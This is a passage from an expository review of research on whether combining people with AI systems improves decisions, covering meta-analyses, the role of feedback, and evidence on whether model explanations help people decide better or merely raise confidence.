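*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with an AI system did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, a difference measured in standard deviations) but worse than the person or the system alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

The outcome depended strongly on which of the two was more accurate. When people were better alone, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and when the system was better alone, the combination fell short of it (g = −0.54). One group of researchers had used the same design for three tasks, two of which were:

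| Task | People alone | System alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the system.

One analysis found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference on average, and it recommended that researchers give both less emphasis. That is reasonable advice for explanations as researchers have usually built them. But the analysis records only whether a display included an explanation, so it counts a LIME highlight that people happened to like the same as the actual weights of a linear model. It therefore cannot show whether faithful explanations work better than unfaithful ones.

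The same three researchers have since built a version that AI agents keep up to date. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. The pattern is similar, with people and AI together showing a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a loss of 0.35 against whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, though only 171 results allow the second comparison. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. Such gains can come from people following the system more often, so they are weak evidence of better judgement. The researchers also caution that these analyses are exploratory and that their checks of the agents' work were small.

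Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the original analysis was too pessimistic because most experiments gave people no chance to learn. They went back to its 74 studies and found that only 10 told participants the correct answer after each case. Among results with explanations, the comparison with the better of person and system was:

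| | Hedges' g | 95% interval | Number of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on each case | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 | 24 |
| No feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 | 148 |

Without feedback, a person may never learn what the explanation of a wrong prediction looks like. This is plausible, but the evidence comes only from comparing different studies, since none of the 74 studies varied feedback within an experiment. Results from individual experiments are also mixed. Bansal and colleagues and Zhang, Liao and Bellamy both gave feedback after every case, and explanations did not beat confidence scores in either study. Outside the laboratory, feedback is often slow or missing. A lender learns years later whether a borrower defaulted, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

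### Liking an explanation and deciding well

Asking people whether an explanation helped is a poor substitute for measuring their decisions. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) describes a study about matching submitted papers to reviewers. Most participants who saw highlights from popular explanation methods thought the highlights were helpful but made significantly worse decisions.

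In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions, then saw the system's answer and finally its explanation. Their accuracy was 49.8% after the answer and 48.8% after the explanation, although their confidence had risen. Participants had been told the system was about 76% accurate, so they were far from using it well. The reported statistics imply only about 27 participants.

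Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, found that neither subjective ratings nor performance on proxy tasks predicted how well people made decisions with a system's help. A typical proxy task is to guess the system's output from its explanation, a human version of the simulatability test that Mayne and colleagues ran with language models. People can do this well without knowing whether the output is right.

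### How seldom researchers test explanations on people

Despite these results, user studies are rare in machine learning research. Of the 617 papers in the literature survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 77% proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% included a user study. User studies are more common in research on human-computer interaction, which the survey did not cover.

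In another survey, Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners how they used explanations. Eight had not tested faithfulness or had assumed it, and only four had run a user study. Fifteen had compared explanations with expert knowledge, which tests plausibility. Respondents most often chose a method because it was easy to use (18) or popular (16), while 10 cited rigorous research behind it. Twenty-six said that explanations had helped moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, and that people can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand.

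They argue that researchers should define what an explanation is for, and test it on that task, before inventing more methods. They answer three objections:

- Existing methods may be too flawed to build a theory on, so it may be better to discard them and try new ones. They reply that foundations need not mean theorems about current methods. They can also mean clear goals and tests for future ones.
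- New methods can bring practical benefits sooner. They reply that shared principles would save effort now wasted on dead ends.
- Theory may follow practice, as it did in deep learning. They reply that deep learning had a clear measure of progress in its rising accuracy, and that research on explanations has none.

The last reply is the strongest, because without an agreed measure researchers cannot tell which of many competing methods is an improvement. The experiments above suggest judging explanations meant to support decisions by whether people decide better with them than they would with only a prediction and a calibrated confidence score. Few explanations have passed that test. It would not suit every purpose, since a developer looking for a bug or a regulator auditing a lender needs to know what the model relied on, whether or not that improves anyone's decisions.

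Moshkovitz and colleagues allow one exception to the need for faithfulness, when a user only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output. An explanation that led people to accept right answers and reject wrong ones would then be good enough, even if it described the model badly. But a designer would have to test it on both right and wrong answers to show that it had this effect.
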